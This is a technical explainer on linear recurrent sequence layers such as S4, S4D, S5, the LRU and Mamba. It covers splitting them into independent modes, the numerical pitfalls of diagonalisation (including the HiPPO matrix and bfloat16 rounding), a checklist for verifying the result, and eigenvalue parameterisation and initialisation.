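# Splitting linear recurrent layers into independent modes, computing the modes with parallel scans, and interpreting them

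## Linear recurrent layers and their modes

A recurrent layer is a part of a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time. It holds a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and at each step it computes a new hidden state from the old one and the current input. The hidden state is the layer's only memory, so a pixel or a word from a thousand steps ago can affect the layer's current output only through those numbers.

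A linear recurrent layer updates its hidden state by multiplying the old state by a matrix and adding a linear function of the input. Since 2021, researchers have built deep networks from such layers that handle sequences of more than 10,000 steps. A change of coordinates splits the hidden state into separate complex numbers, called modes, each of which decays at its own rate and oscillates at its own frequency without affecting the others. This split makes the layer fast to compute and helps people interpret a trained layer, because each mode has a simple description.

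### The recurrence

Write u_k for the input at step k, x_k for the hidden state and y_k for the output. The classical recurrent layer is

x_k = σ(A x_(k-1) + B u_k), y_k = C x_k + D u_k,

where σ is a function such as tanh that squashes each number separately. The matrix A, which carries the state from one step to the next, is the transition matrix. B feeds the input in, C forms the output from the state, and D passes the input straight through. Training adjusts all four. Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, call the layer linear if σ is the identity, in other words if the squashing function is simply absent. That leaves

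x_k = A x_(k-1) + B u_k, y_k = Re(C x_k) + D u_k,

where Re takes the real part and matters only once the state is complex.

Dropping σ changes what happens to an old input. In a nonlinear layer the effect of an input depends on the state it arrives in, and every later σ distorts it again. In a linear layer the effects just add up. Starting from a zero state, x_0 = B u_0, then x_1 = AB u_0 + B u_1, and in general

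x_k = B u_k + AB u_(k-1) + A²B u_(k-2) + … + A^k B u_0.

An input from j steps ago contributes A^j B u_(k-j) to the state, regardless of the other inputs. (The formula that Orvieto and colleagues print for the sum of these contributions stops one term short; Gupta, Gu and Berant (2022) give the correct limit in *Diagonal State Spaces are as Effective as Structured State Spaces*.) A layer with one input channel and one output channel is therefore fully described by its kernel, the list of numbers it outputs in response to a single input of 1 followed by zeros. The output at any step is the sum of the current and past inputs weighted by the kernel. The matrix D only adds to the kernel's first entry, and most of the analysis can omit it.

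Powers of A are awkward when A is a full matrix, because every number in the state then feeds into every other one. When A is diagonal they are trivial. Row n of the update becomes a recurrence in a single number:

x_(n,k) = λ_n x_(n,k-1) + b_n u_k.

A change of coordinates turns almost any matrix A into a diagonal one without altering what the layer computes, although in floating-point arithmetic it can introduce large errors. The new coordinates "do not interact", as Gupta and colleagues put it, so a computer can calculate each one separately. A mode is one of these coordinates, together with its eigenvalue λ_n, input weight b_n and output weight c_n. The mathematics is not new. *Modal Representation*, part of an online text on digital filters at DSPRelated, describes the diagonalised system as a bank of N parallel one-pole filters, which are about the simplest filters with feedback.

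### One mode after a single input

The eigenvalues of a real matrix are in general complex, and they are easiest to handle here in polar form. Polar form describes a complex number λ as a point in a plane, using its distance from the origin, called the magnitude |λ|, and its angle θ from the positive real axis. Multiplying two complex numbers multiplies their magnitudes and adds their angles. Orvieto and colleagues write each eigenvalue as λ = exp(-ν + iθ), which has magnitude e^(-ν) and angle θ.

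Take λ = 0.9·exp(iπ/6), a magnitude of 0.9 and an angle of 30 degrees. Let the mode start at zero with an input weight of 1, and feed in a single 1 followed by zeros. The mode jumps to 1. Every later step shrinks it by a tenth and turns it by 30 degrees, so it spirals inwards:

| Step | Magnitude | Angle | Real part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0° | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 30° | 0.779 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 90° | 0.000 |
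| 6 | 0.531 | 180° | -0.531 |
| 9 | 0.387 | 270° | 0.000 |
| 12 | 0.282 | 360° | 0.282 |

The time constant, -1/ln|λ|, is the number of steps in which the mode shrinks by a factor of e. Here it is 9.5 steps. The half-life is ln 2 times the time constant, or 6.6 steps. The period, the number of steps for one full turn, is 2π/|θ|, here 12 steps. This mode shrinks to 28% of its initial size in one turn, so it barely oscillates.

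An eigenvalue's magnitude alone sets its mode's decay, and its angle alone sets the frequency. A mode with angle 0 fades without oscillating, and one with angle π flips its sign at every step, which is the fastest oscillation possible in a discrete sequence. A mode with magnitude above 1 grows, and at 1.01 it grows about 21,000-fold in 1,000 steps. Designers therefore keep the eigenvalues inside the unit circle. *State Space Models as Foundation Models* (Amo Alonso, Sieber and Zeilinger, 2024) uses control theory to explain why long memory requires eigenvalues very close to the circle. A magnitude of 0.99 gives a time constant of only 99.5 steps. For a time constant of 16,384 steps, the length of the longest sequences in the standard benchmark, the magnitude has to be about 0.99994.

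Eigenvalues are easy to misread because many papers state those of a continuous-time system, which is then converted to a discrete one using a step size Δ. In *TIDES* (2026), for example, the real part of an eigenvalue sets a mode's decay rate and the imaginary part sets its frequency. A continuous-time eigenvalue a corresponds to the discrete eigenvalue λ = exp(Δa). An eigenvalue of -0.5 therefore means smooth decay in continuous time, but a halving with a sign flip at every step in discrete time.

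### The kernel as a sum of modes

Now feed the same single 1 into a whole layer. Each mode runs through its own spiral, and the output weights add the spirals together:

K_k = Re(c_1 b_1 λ_1^k + … + c_N b_N λ_N^k).

The product r_n = c_n b_n is the residue of mode n. If the residue has magnitude |r| and angle φ, the mode contributes a decaying oscillation, |r|·|λ|^k·cos(θk + φ), to the kernel. The eigenvalue determines how fast the oscillation decays and its frequency, while the residue sets its initial amplitude and phase. Even a mode with a time constant of 10,000 steps has almost no effect on the output if its residue is near zero.

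The kernel depends on b_n and c_n only through their product, as *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models* (Gu, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) points out. Doubling b_n and halving c_n leaves the kernel unchanged, so the size of an input weight means little without the output weight that goes with it. In a layer with several channels, a mode has a separate residue for each pair of input and output channels.

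The formula takes the real part because the layer should turn real sequences into real sequences, and a single complex mode does not. After one step, the example mode is 0.779 + 0.450i. If A is a real matrix, its complex eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs, with equal magnitudes and opposite angles, so 0.9·exp(iπ/6) is paired with 0.9·exp(-iπ/6). When the two modes are added, their imaginary parts cancel and their real parts double, which leaves 2·Re(r λ^k). A program therefore needs to store only one member of each pair. *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (Smith, Warrington and Linderman, 2022) halves the time and memory of its main computation this way. Orvieto and colleagues do not build in conjugate pairs and just keep the real part.

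The two approaches are equivalent except for the factor of 2, which training can absorb into C. The factor still complicates comparing residues between codebases. The S4D paper by Gu and colleagues takes twice the real part, while the code in Gu, Karamcheti and Rush, *Diagonal State Space Models (The Annotated S4D)*, takes the real part without doubling it.

### The layer inside a deep network

A linear recurrent layer can compute only linear functions of its input sequence, and so can a stack of them, because a chain of linear maps is itself linear. In practice, the layers alternate with nonlinear blocks that act on each time step separately, so only the recurrence moves information between steps. *Universality of Linear Recurrences Followed by Non-linear Projections* (2023) covers a family of models that all use this interleaving. The networks of Orvieto and colleagues stack six units,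 each consisting of a normalisation, the recurrence, a small gated nonlinear block and a skip connection that adds the unit's input to its output.

Removing σ from the recurrence improved accuracy on four tasks when Orvieto and colleagues tested it on the Long Range Arena, a set of classification tasks on sequences of about 1,000 to 16,000 steps. They changed only the recurrence and kept the rest of the architecture. On ListOps, which consists of nested mathematical expressions, accuracy rose from 43.9% with tanh to 50.4% without it. It rose from 69.9% to 72.2% on images presented as a sequence of pixels, from 87.2% to 89.1% on text, and by only 0.2 points on document retrieval. None of the versions beat guessing on the two hardest tasks, Pathfinder and Path-X, so linearity alone did not produce long memory.

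They argue that so little is lost because the position-wise blocks create new, higher frequencies, which the next recurrence can work on. On its own, a linear layer with a fixed kernel can only strengthen, weaken or delay the frequencies already in its input.

### From S4 to the Linear Recurrent Unit

The first of these models was S4, introduced by Gu, Goel and Ré (2021) in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*. They built a layer from a continuous-time linear system (a "state-space model" in control theory) and took its transition matrix from HiPPO, a theory of how a state can compress the history of a signal. S4 was the first model to solve Path-X, with 88% accuracy; all earlier models had scored at chance. Its matrix was diagonal plus a low-rank correction, because diagonalising the HiPPO matrix produces numbers too large to compute with, and the correction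 required a complicated algorithm. Gupta and colleagues removed the correction. Their model, DSS, averaged 81.9% on the Long Range Arena, against 80.2% for S4 in their own runs. S4D, from the 2022 paper by Gu, Gupta and colleagues, reduced the kernel computation to two lines of code and explained why removing the correction is harmless: as the state grows, the truncated matrix gives the same kernel as the original. These layers all ran a separate small system for every channel. In S5, Smith and colleagues used one system with many inputs and outputs instead, and replaced the convolution with a parallel scan, a method for computing all time steps at once. S5 averaged 87.4%. The Linear Recurrent Unit (LRU) of Orvieto and colleagues dropped continuous time. It trains the eigenvalues directly as discrete-time numbers and normalises the inputs so that slow modes do not grow too large. It came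 close to S4D and S5 on every task, including 94.2% on Path-X, which suggests that much of the theory behind S4 was useful for finding these layers but is not needed to build them.

### Fixed and input-dependent transitions

All of these layers are time-invariant, meaning they use the same transition matrix at every step, whatever the input. The kernel depends on this property, but Gu and Dao (2023) argued in *Mamba* that the property is also a handicap. Their example is a copying task in which the tokens to reproduce lie at random positions among irrelevant ones. A fixed kernel weights an input by how long ago it came and not by what it was, so it cannot pick out the right tokens. Mamba computes the step size, B and C from the current input, so the transition differs from step to step. Because A is still diagonal, the modes do not mix, but each mode's time constant now changes with every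 token, and no single kernel describes the layer.

Mamba-2 reduced the transition to one real decay factor between 0 and 1 per step, which rules out oscillation. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) restored complex-valued states, and its model almost perfectly solves synthetic arithmetic tasks on which Mamba-2 does no better than random guessing. Large hybrid language models now use Mamba-2 layers and layers of a related design, Gated DeltaNet. The subject here is time-invariant layers, because only their modes have fixed decay rates and frequencies. Findings about these modes do not necessarily apply to the recurrent layers in those language models.

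### Why modes attract interpretability researchers

Before S4, researchers could only find modes in nonlinear recurrent networks by approximation. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained nonlinear networks to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They searched for fixed points, states that hardly change when the input is zero, and found about 500 per network. They made a linear approximation of the network around each fixed point and computed its eigenvalues and time constants, using the formula above. In one network trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, and the next two had time constants of about 100. The average review was about 175 words long, so only a few modes could carry information from the beginning of an average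 review to its end.

The modes found this way are those of an approximation to the trained network. Each fixed point has its own matrix and therefore its own modes. The method relies on a theorem, reviewed in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021), that guarantees only that the approximation is qualitatively right in a neighbourhood of certain fixed points.

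A linear recurrent layer's eigenvalues are the same in every state and for every input, so the layer can be split into modes exactly, without finding fixed points or restricting the analysis to a neighbourhood around them. In *An explicit operator explains end-to-end computation in the modern neural networks*, Shikder, Dey and colleagues (2026) see this as a chance to derive what a network does from its equations, whereas researchers studying Transformers mostly have to observe behaviour case by case. They trained an S4D network to classify noisy signals as a 15 Hz wave, a 20 Hz wave, or noise alone. A single mode, the one whose frequency was closest to the 15–20 Hz band, had clearly different energy in each class.

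The task suits the method because the classes differ in exactly the property a mode responds to. For real-world sequences, Shikder and colleagues find that the linear recurrence is not enough and that the nonlinear step after it makes the modes interact. The split is exact only for the recurrence, up to the first position-wise block.

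## Diagonalising a recurrence and checking that the result can be trusted

When a layer is split into modes, the effect of rounding errors depends on the change of coordinates. Most matrices cause no trouble, but for some, including S4's HiPPO matrix, the modes are so large and so sensitive to tiny errors that they are useless for computing and misleading to look at.

### The procedure

An eigenvector of A is a nonzero vector v for which A v = λ v, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. If A has N independent eigenvectors, we can make them the columns of a matrix P and put their eigenvalues, in the same order, in a diagonal matrix Λ. Then AP = PΛ, so A = P Λ P⁻¹. Standard numerical libraries compute P and Λ in O(N³) operations, and they do this only once for a fixed layer.

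Now describe the state by z_k = P⁻¹ x_k instead of x_k. Multiplying the update by P⁻¹ from the left gives

z_k = Λ z_(k-1) + P⁻¹B u_k, y_k = CP z_k + D u_k.

So P⁻¹B replaces B, CP replaces C, and D stays the same. The output weights C are multiplied by P, not its inverse, because the old state is x_k = P z_k. Orvieto and colleagues mistakenly print CP⁻¹. Gu and colleagues have CP in the S4 paper, and the corresponding proof in *ParalESN* (2026) also multiplies the weights after the recurrence by the eigenvector matrix itself.

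Diagonalising the recurrence leaves its kernel unchanged. The kernel's entry at step k was C A^k B and is now CP Λ^k P⁻¹B. The two are equal because every inner P⁻¹P cancels in A^k = (PΛP⁻¹)^k, leaving P Λ^k P⁻¹.

P is not unique, because any nonzero multiple of an eigenvector is also an eigenvector. Rescaling an eigenvector changes the mode's input and output weights but not its residue.

### A decaying rotation by hand

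Take the eigenvalue from the earlier example, with magnitude 0.9 and an angle of 30 degrees, and build a real matrix that does the same thing to points in a plane. Written row by row, it is

A = ((0.779, -0.450), (0.450, 0.779)).

Let the input enter the first coordinate, B = (1, 0)ᵀ, and let the output be the first coordinate, C = (1, 0).

The eigenvalues solve (0.779 - λ)² + 0.450² = 0, so λ = 0.779 ± 0.450i, which is 0.9·exp(±iπ/6). The eigenvectors are (1, -i) and (1, i). Hence

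P = ((1, 1), (-i, i)), P⁻¹ = ((1/2, i/2), (1/2, -i/2)).

This gives P⁻¹B = (1/2, 1/2)ᵀ and CP = (1, 1), so both residues are 1/2. The kernel is half of λ^k plus half of its conjugate, or 0.9^k·cos(30°·k), which begins 1, 0.779, 0.405, 0. Multiplying B by A repeatedly gives (1, 0), (0.779, 0.450), (0.405, 0.701) and (0, 0.729), whose first coordinates match the kernel. Using CP⁻¹ instead of CP would make the first kernel value 0.25 + 0.25i instead of 1, so checking that value alone is enough to catch the mistake.

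The matrix A in this example also shows how to avoid complex numbers. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (Rochau, 2026) replaces each complex number a + ib with the block ((a, -b), (b, a)), so that products of complex numbers become products of blocks. A real matrix with a full set of eigenvectors then becomes block diagonal, with a single number for each real eigenvalue and a 2×2 block for each conjugate pair. The new basis vectors for a pair are the real part of one eigenvector and minus its imaginary part. According to Orvieto and colleagues, this real block form runs almost as efficiently as the complex version. The decay and frequency of a mode are the same in both forms.

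### Why "almost every matrix" is weak comfort

A matrix can lack a full set of eigenvectors only if two of its eigenvalues are exactly equal. Two eigenvalues are equal only when a certain polynomial in the matrix entries is zero, and the matrices that satisfy this equation take up no volume in the space of all matrices. A matrix with random entries therefore has a full set of eigenvectors with probability one. Gu and colleagues state this as a proposition in the S4D paper and immediately warn that it ignores how a computer represents numbers.

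The exceptions are called defective matrices. The standard example is the Jordan block ((λ, 1), (0, λ)), whose eigenvectors all lie along (1, 0). Its powers are ((λ^k, kλ^(k-1)), (0, λ^k)). If the input enters the second coordinate and the output is the first, the kernel is k·λ^(k-1). For λ = 0.9, it rises from 0 to 3.87 at steps 9 and 10, then decays. No sum of pure decays and oscillations gives exactly this curve, so the layer has no modes in the sense used here.

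Exact defectiveness is indeed rare. Being close to it is not, and it causes much the same trouble. Move one eigenvalue by a thousandth:

A = ((0.9, 1), (0, 0.901)).

The eigenvalues now differ, and A has two eigenvectors, (1, 0) and (1, 0.001). They point in almost the same direction, so the matrix that recovers coordinates along them, P⁻¹ = ((1, -1000), (0, 1000)), has large entries. The condition number κ(P) measures this as the largest factor by which P stretches any vector, divided by the smallest. Here it is about 2,000, while perpendicular eigenvectors of equal length give 1, the best possible value. As a rule of thumb, a calculation that passes through P and P⁻¹ can lose about log₁₀ κ(P) decimal digits, which is about three here.

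With the same input and output as before, the kernel is 1000·(0.901^k - 0.9^k). The next table shows the two modes and their sum. The last two columns show the effect of rounding to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training that keeps between two and three significant digits. Rounding changes 0.9 to 0.8984 and 0.901 to 0.9023, and the arithmetic is otherwise exact.

| Step | Mode with λ = 0.901 | Mode with λ = 0.9 | Kernel | Kernel after rounding A | Kernel after rounding Λ |
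|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | -1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 901 | -900 | 1 | 1 | 3.91 |
| 5 | 593.8 | -590.5 | 3.29 | 3.29 | 12.84 |
| 10 | 352.6 | -348.7 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 15.19 |
| 50 | 5.45 | -5.15 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1.14 |

The same rounding barely changes the original recurrence but makes the diagonalised one wrong by a factor of about four. In single precision, which has about seven digits, the error would be a few parts in 100,000, and in double precision it would be negligible.

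A separate problem, which higher precision does not solve, is that modes can be much larger than the kernel they add up to. In one layer, the kernel never exceeds 3.9, but two of the modes start at 1,000 and nearly cancel, so neither mode alone describes anything visible in the output.

The eigenvalues are also sensitive to small changes in A. By the Bauer–Fike theorem, if A changes by a matrix of size ε, every new eigenvalue lies within κ(P)·ε of an old one. Changing the zero in the lower left corner of A to -0.000001 moves the eigenvalues by 0.001, to 0.9005 ± 0.00087i, which is within the bound of 0.002. The two plain decays become an oscillation with a period of about 6,500 steps, but the kernel at step 10 changes by less than two parts in 100,000.

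### The HiPPO matrix

The HiPPO matrix, the best-known case in this field, has much worse-conditioned eigenvectors. In continuous time, it has -(n+1) on the diagonal, -√(2n+1)·√(2k+1) below it and zeros above it, with rows n and columns k counted from 0. Its eigenvalues are -1, -2, -3 and so on, which shows that eigenvectors can be badly conditioned even when the eigenvalues are well separated.

Gu and colleagues worked out the eigenvectors in the S4 paper and found entries as large as 2^(4N/3). For 64 states that is of the order of 10²⁵, and double precision carries about 16 digits. The impulse response of the state shows where such numbers come from. Its entries are Legendre polynomials in e^(-t), multiplied by e^(-t). The sixth one is

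√11·e^(-t)·(252e^(-5t) - 630e^(-4t) + 560e^(-3t) - 210e^(-2t) + 30e^(-t) - 1).

The whole expression stays below 3.4, but one of its modes starts at about 2,090. In the 21st entry, the sum stays below 6.5, but the largest mode starts above 3·10¹⁴. Rounding that mode alone to double precision can change the sum by a few hundredths.

The numerical problem is in the eigenvectors, not the recurrence itself. *Fast convolution algorithm for state space models* (2024) discretises a HiPPO matrix with 100 states and computes its powers without eigenvectors, reaching an accuracy of about 10⁻¹⁴ in double precision. Proving that the matrix is diagonalisable doesn't help much. *TensorSSM* (2026) does so for the HiPPO matrix and notes that the condition number of the eigenvector matrix is finite before turning to the Bauer–Fike theorem. That number is finite for every diagonalisable matrix, but here it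 grows exponentially with the number of states, which makes the theorem's bound too loose to be useful.

S4D avoids the problem by diagonalising a different matrix. The HiPPO matrix equals a normal matrix (one with perpendicular eigenvectors, so κ = 1) minus the rank-one matrix p pᵀ, where p_n = √(n + 1/2). Gu and colleagues drop p pᵀ, halve B to compensate, and diagonalise the normal matrix.

*Robustifying State-Space Models for Long Sequences via Approximate Diagonalization* (Yu, Nigmetov and colleagues, 2024) shows that S4D's agreement with the full matrix at large state sizes is weaker than it seems. For any one sufficiently smooth input, the gap between the outputs of S4D and S4 at initialisation shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of states. But for every n there is some input on which the outputs differ by an amount that does not shrink as n grows. This happens because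 S4D's modes are lightly damped oscillators, and an input that oscillates at the frequency of one of the fast modes resonates with it and produces a large response. The full HiPPO matrix responds smoothly at all frequencies.

They demonstrated it with 32 states by feeding in cosines for 1,000 steps of size 0.001. At frequencies 200 and 500 the outputs of both systems stayed at around 0.01 or less. At 322.5, S4D's output reached about 0.2. Yu and colleagues write that it "blows up", which is a strong word for a response that remains bounded, but it is some twenty times larger than at the other two frequencies. (In a different experiment they place the sensitive frequency at 325.4. The two figures agree: the bilinear rule, which they used to convert the system to discrete steps, shifts 325.4 to about 322.6.)

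The problem also affects trained networks. Yu and colleagues trained a four-layer S4D network to classify CIFAR-10 images as sequences of pixels, keeping the transition matrix fixed, and then added 10% cosine noise to the test images. When the cosine's frequency matched a resonance, accuracy dropped below 30%. When they trained the transition matrix too, the resonances weakened slightly but never disappeared. They chose this noise to make S4D fail, and they point out that the sensitive frequencies become sparser as the state grows, so ordinary data may rarely hit one.

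### Perturbing before diagonalising

Yu and colleagues' remedy is to add a small matrix E to the HiPPO matrix and diagonalise the sum. The eigenvalues they get are not close to HiPPO's own -1, -2, -3, but the layer's response is close to the original. Numerical analysts distinguish the forward error, which is how wrong the computed eigenvalues are, from the backward error, which is how far one would have to change the matrix to make them exactly right. Only the backward error matters here, because a designer needs a diagonal layer that behaves like the HiPPO layer, not one with the same eigenvalues.

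How close depends on the size of E. With B and C scaled to size 1 and E no larger than ε, the response at any frequency changes by at most (2 ln n + 4)·ε, plus a term of order ε². A smaller E leaves the eigenvectors worse conditioned, so there is a trade-off, and they search for a good E by gradient descent on κ plus a multiple of E's size. For 64 states, where the HiPPO matrix has a size of about 2,600, they obtained:

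| Size of E | Condition number of the eigenvectors |
|---|---|
| 38.9 | 15 |
| 3.19 | 134 |
| 0.27 | 1,220 |

So changing the matrix by about one part in 10,000 brings the condition number from astronomical down to about a thousand.

The error bound guarantees little here, because ε is an absolute size and the HiPPO matrix is large. In the image experiment, E was about a tenth the size of the HiPPO matrix, which for 32 states means an ε of about 65. The bound then allows an error of about 700 in a response that cannot exceed 3.3. In practice the errors are far smaller. With random perturbations of size 0.1, the worst error over all frequencies fell roughly as 1/n² instead of growing with ln n. The support for the method at the sizes used in practice therefore comes from experiments rather than from the bound.

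There is good evidence that the perturbed model, S4-PTD, is robust to noise. Its accuracy stayed fairly steady across all noise frequencies, including those at which S4D failed. The evidence that perturbation improves ordinary accuracy is weaker. S4-PTD averaged 86.6% on the Long Range Arena, against 84.9% for S4D and 86.1% for S4. Much of the gain over S4D came from Path-X, where accuracy rose from 92.0% to 96.4%, but the S4D figures come from the original paper, and Orvieto and colleagues got 97.5% on Path-X from a carefully tuned S4D. The same change raised S5's average from 87.5% to 87.6%.

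### One basis for all steps

Everything so far assumes that A is the same at every step. Suppose it depends on the input, so that step k uses its own matrix A_k = P_k Λ_k P_k⁻¹. Using each step's own eigenvectors as coordinates, z_k = P_k⁻¹ x_k, gives

z_k = Λ_k (P_k⁻¹ P_(k-1)) z_(k-1) + P_k⁻¹ B_k u_k.

The product in brackets converts the previous step's coordinates to the current ones. It is generally a full matrix, so it mixes the modes again. It becomes the identity only if all steps can use the same P.

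One basis diagonalises all the transitions exactly when each transition is diagonalisable and every pair commutes, meaning that the order of multiplication does not matter. Commuting is necessary because diagonal matrices commute, so matrices that share a basis of eigenvectors must commute too. The converse, that commuting diagonalisable matrices share such a basis, is a classical theorem, which Rochau applies to sequence models. The decaying rotation above and the matrix ((0.9, 0), (0, 0.5)) are each diagonalisable but do not commute. Starting from (1, 0), applying the rotation first gives (0.701, 0.225), and applying it second gives (0.701, 0.405).

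By this criterion, S4D, the LRU and Mamba 1 to 3 can be split into modes, even though Mamba's decay rates change with the input. DeltaNet, DeltaProduct and RWKV-7 cannot be split this way except in degenerate settings. Gated DeltaNet cannot be split either, because multiplying DeltaNet's transition matrices by numbers does not make them commute.

Rochau also describes a loophole, though it is of little use. If every transition is invertible, one can take z_k = (A_k ⋯ A_1)⁻¹ x_k as the state, which removes the transition and leaves z_k = z_(k-1) plus an input term. But the input and output weights at each step then depend on all the inputs up to that point, so the work moves into computing those weights.

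Sharing eigenvectors reduces the computation a layer needs, since combining two dense N×N transitions takes on the order of N³ operations against N for diagonal ones, as *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) notes. It also limits what the layer can compute. *On the Expressiveness and Length Generalization of Selective State-Space Models* (2024) considers layers that imitate a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it receives symbols. If the transitions share their eigenvectors and the input acts only through them, a single layer can imitate only automata whose final state does not depend on the order of the symbols. The second condition is restrictive, because ordinary layers also add an input term, which makes order matter. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) allows the input term and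 shows that dense transitions with fixed eigenvectors, written W diag(a) W⁻¹ with W fixed, remain within the same class of constant-depth circuits as diagonal ones.

### Converting a dense layer and training a diagonal one

If P is well conditioned, diagonalising a trained layer keeps its outputs the same and reduces the computation per step. Training a layer that is diagonal from the start generally leads to different weights than training a dense layer and then diagonalising it, even though almost every dense layer has a diagonal equivalent.

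Reservoir networks, which have random, fixed recurrent weights and train only their output weights, show the difference clearly. *Fast Linear Reservoirs via Diagonalization* (de Coudenhove, Bendi-Ouis and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to make linear ones diagonal. The first method moves a trained network into its eigenvector coordinates, which preserves its behaviour. The second fits the output weights directly in those coordinates. The usual fitting method, ridge regression, penalises large weights, and weights that are small in one set of coordinates may be large in the other. To produce the same network, the penalty therefore has to change from α times the identity matrix to α·PᵀP. The third method draws the eigenvalues directly, without building the dense matrix, and gave accuracy comparable to that of standard linear reservoirs.

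Gradient descent depends on coordinates in a similar way. A small change to each entry of A can change its eigenvalues by a large amount, and optimisers such as Adam also rescale every parameter separately. Orvieto and colleagues trained dense and diagonal layers, choosing the diagonal layer's initial eigenvalues to match the distribution for a large random dense matrix. Switching to the diagonal layer raised accuracy from 72.2% to 86.5% on pixel sequences and from 50.4% to 58.8% on ListOps. They call the improvement surprising, but also found the diagonal model less stable to train in some experiments.

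Having the right eigenvalues is not enough either. In the S4D paper, Gu and colleagues tried a diagonal layer that starts with exactly HiPPO's eigenvalues, -1, -2, -3 and so on. It scored 5.5 percentage points lower than their reference version on pixel sequences and 10.2 points lower on spoken words. To reproduce HiPPO's kernels, its output weights would have to be the enormous, cancelling numbers described above.

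A layer that is diagonal from the start has no P, so there is no conversion to check. But it can still learn two nearly equal eigenvalues with large opposite residues, in which case its modes are no easier to interpret than those of the 2×2 example.

### Checklist

1. Confirm that the transition matrix is the same at every step. If it is not, collect the matrices from a sample of steps and compute A_i A_j - A_j A_i for pairs of them. If the result is clearly different from zero, no single change of basis will do.
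2. Compute P and Λ in double precision, scale the columns of P to length 1, and write down κ(P). Compare it with the precision in which the layer will run. A value of 2,000 can cost three of the seven digits in single precision, and bfloat16 does not have three to lose.
3. Compute the kernel from C A^k B and from CP Λ^k P⁻¹B over the full sequence length, with the second in the precision the layer will use. Do not settle for comparing outputs on a few smooth inputs: S4D and S4 agree on those and still differ at the resonances.
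4. Compare the largest residue with the largest kernel value. In the 2×2 example they are 1,000 and 3.9, which means that the modes mostly cancel.
5. Add random noise of about a millionth of A's size to A and diagonalise again. Only the digits of an eigenvalue that survive this are worth reporting.
6. If any of this fails, either keep the offending eigenvalues together in one small triangular block, or perturb the matrix before diagonalising it and repeat step 3 against the original layer.

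## Parameterising and initialising the modes

The designer of a layer that is diagonal from the start chooses the initial eigenvalues directly, along with a formula that converts unconstrained trainable parameters into eigenvalues and a rule for the size of the input weights. These choices strongly affect accuracy. They also matter for interpreting the modes, because training often seems to leave the frequencies close to their initial values.

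### S4D: modes defined in continuous time

In S4D each mode starts out as a differential equation, x′(t) = a x(t) + b u(t). The continuous-time eigenvalue a = -α + iω has a decay rate α and a frequency ω. The input sequence supplies a new value only every Δ units of time, so the conversion to discrete steps needs an assumption about the input in between. The zero-order hold assumes that each value stays constant for one whole step. The equation then has an exact solution over that step:

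x_k = e^(Δa) x_(k-1) + ((e^(Δa) - 1)/a)·b u_k.

The discrete eigenvalue λ = e^(Δa) has magnitude e^(-Δα) and angle Δω, so the time constant is 1/(Δα) steps and the period is 2π/(Δω) steps. When Δ|a| is small, the coefficient of u_k is close to Δb.

Training adjusts the logarithm of α, which keeps α positive and stops the mode from growing. Each channel has its own Δ, also trained as a logarithm, and Gu and colleagues draw its starting value between 0.001 and 0.1, uniformly on a logarithmic scale. The input weights start at 1 and the output weights at random values. For the eigenvalues, they propose two simple formulas, with n counting from 0:

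S4D-Lin: a_n = -1/2 + iπn

S4D-Inv: a_n = -1/2 + i(N/π)·(N/(2n+1) - 1)

S4D-Lin spaces the frequencies evenly, like the terms of a Fourier series. S4D-Inv approximates the eigenvalues of the normal matrix that S4D takes from HiPPO. (Orvieto and colleagues print n+1 in place of 2n+1. Gu and colleagues tested a version with n+1, and it scored 2.6 points lower on pixel sequences and 39.8 points lower on spoken words.)

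With N = 64, a channel stores 32 modes, one from each conjugate pair. For Δ = 0.001, some of them are:

| n | S4D-Lin ω | S4D-Lin period (steps) | S4D-Inv ω | S4D-Inv period (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 1,283 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 3.14 | 2,000 | 414 | 15.2 |
| 2 | 6.28 | 1,000 | 240 | 26.1 |
| 10 | 31.4 | 200 | 41.7 | 151 |
| 31 | 97.4 | 64.5 | 0.32 | 19,431 |

Every mode in the table has a time constant of 2,000 steps. The slowest-rotating S4D-Inv mode decays almost to zero long before it completes a turn, so in practice it does not oscillate.

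The range of the starting frequencies matters more than their exact positions. When Gu and colleagues multiplied all the frequencies by 100, S4D-Lin lost 7.9 points on pixel sequences and S4D-Inv lost 52.3 points on spoken words. Dividing them by 100 lowered the scores of S4D-Lin and S4D-Inv on pixel sequences by 7.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. Drawing the frequencies at random over the original range lowered scores much less, by 0.3 to 0.4 points on pixel sequences and 0.5 to 3.1 points on spoken words.

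### The LRU: modes defined in discrete time

The Linear Recurrent Unit has no Δ. Orvieto and colleagues write each eigenvalue as

λ = exp(-exp(ν_log) + iθ)

and train ν_log and θ. The inner exponential is positive for every ν_log, so |λ| stays below 1 whatever the optimiser does. It also gives fine control close to the unit circle: lowering ν_log by 0.69 doubles the time constant, whether that is 10 steps or 10,000.

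The starting eigenvalues are random points in a ring between radii r_min and r_max. Drawing |λ|² uniformly between r_min² and r_max², and θ uniformly between 0 and 2π, covers the ring evenly, because the area inside a circle grows with the square of its radius. Radii of 0 and 1 give the full disc, which matches the eigenvalues of a large random matrix. This is a poor start for long sequences because half of the modes have a magnitude below 0.71, and so a time constant of less than three steps, while only 2% have a magnitude above 0.99. A ring from 0.9 to 0.99 gives time constants between 9.5 and 99.5 steps.

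Slow modes accumulate large states. If the input is white noise (independent random values) with variance 1 and the input weight is 1, the mean squared size of the state settles at

1 + |λ|² + |λ|⁴ + … = 1/(1 - |λ|²).

For uncorrelated inputs with mean square 1, the mean square of a mode's state grows to about 50 when |λ| is 0.99 and about 500 when it is 0.999. The LRU therefore multiplies each mode's input by a trainable factor initialised to √(1 - |λ|²), which brings the mean square back to 1. Recomputing the factor from λ at every training step worked about as well.

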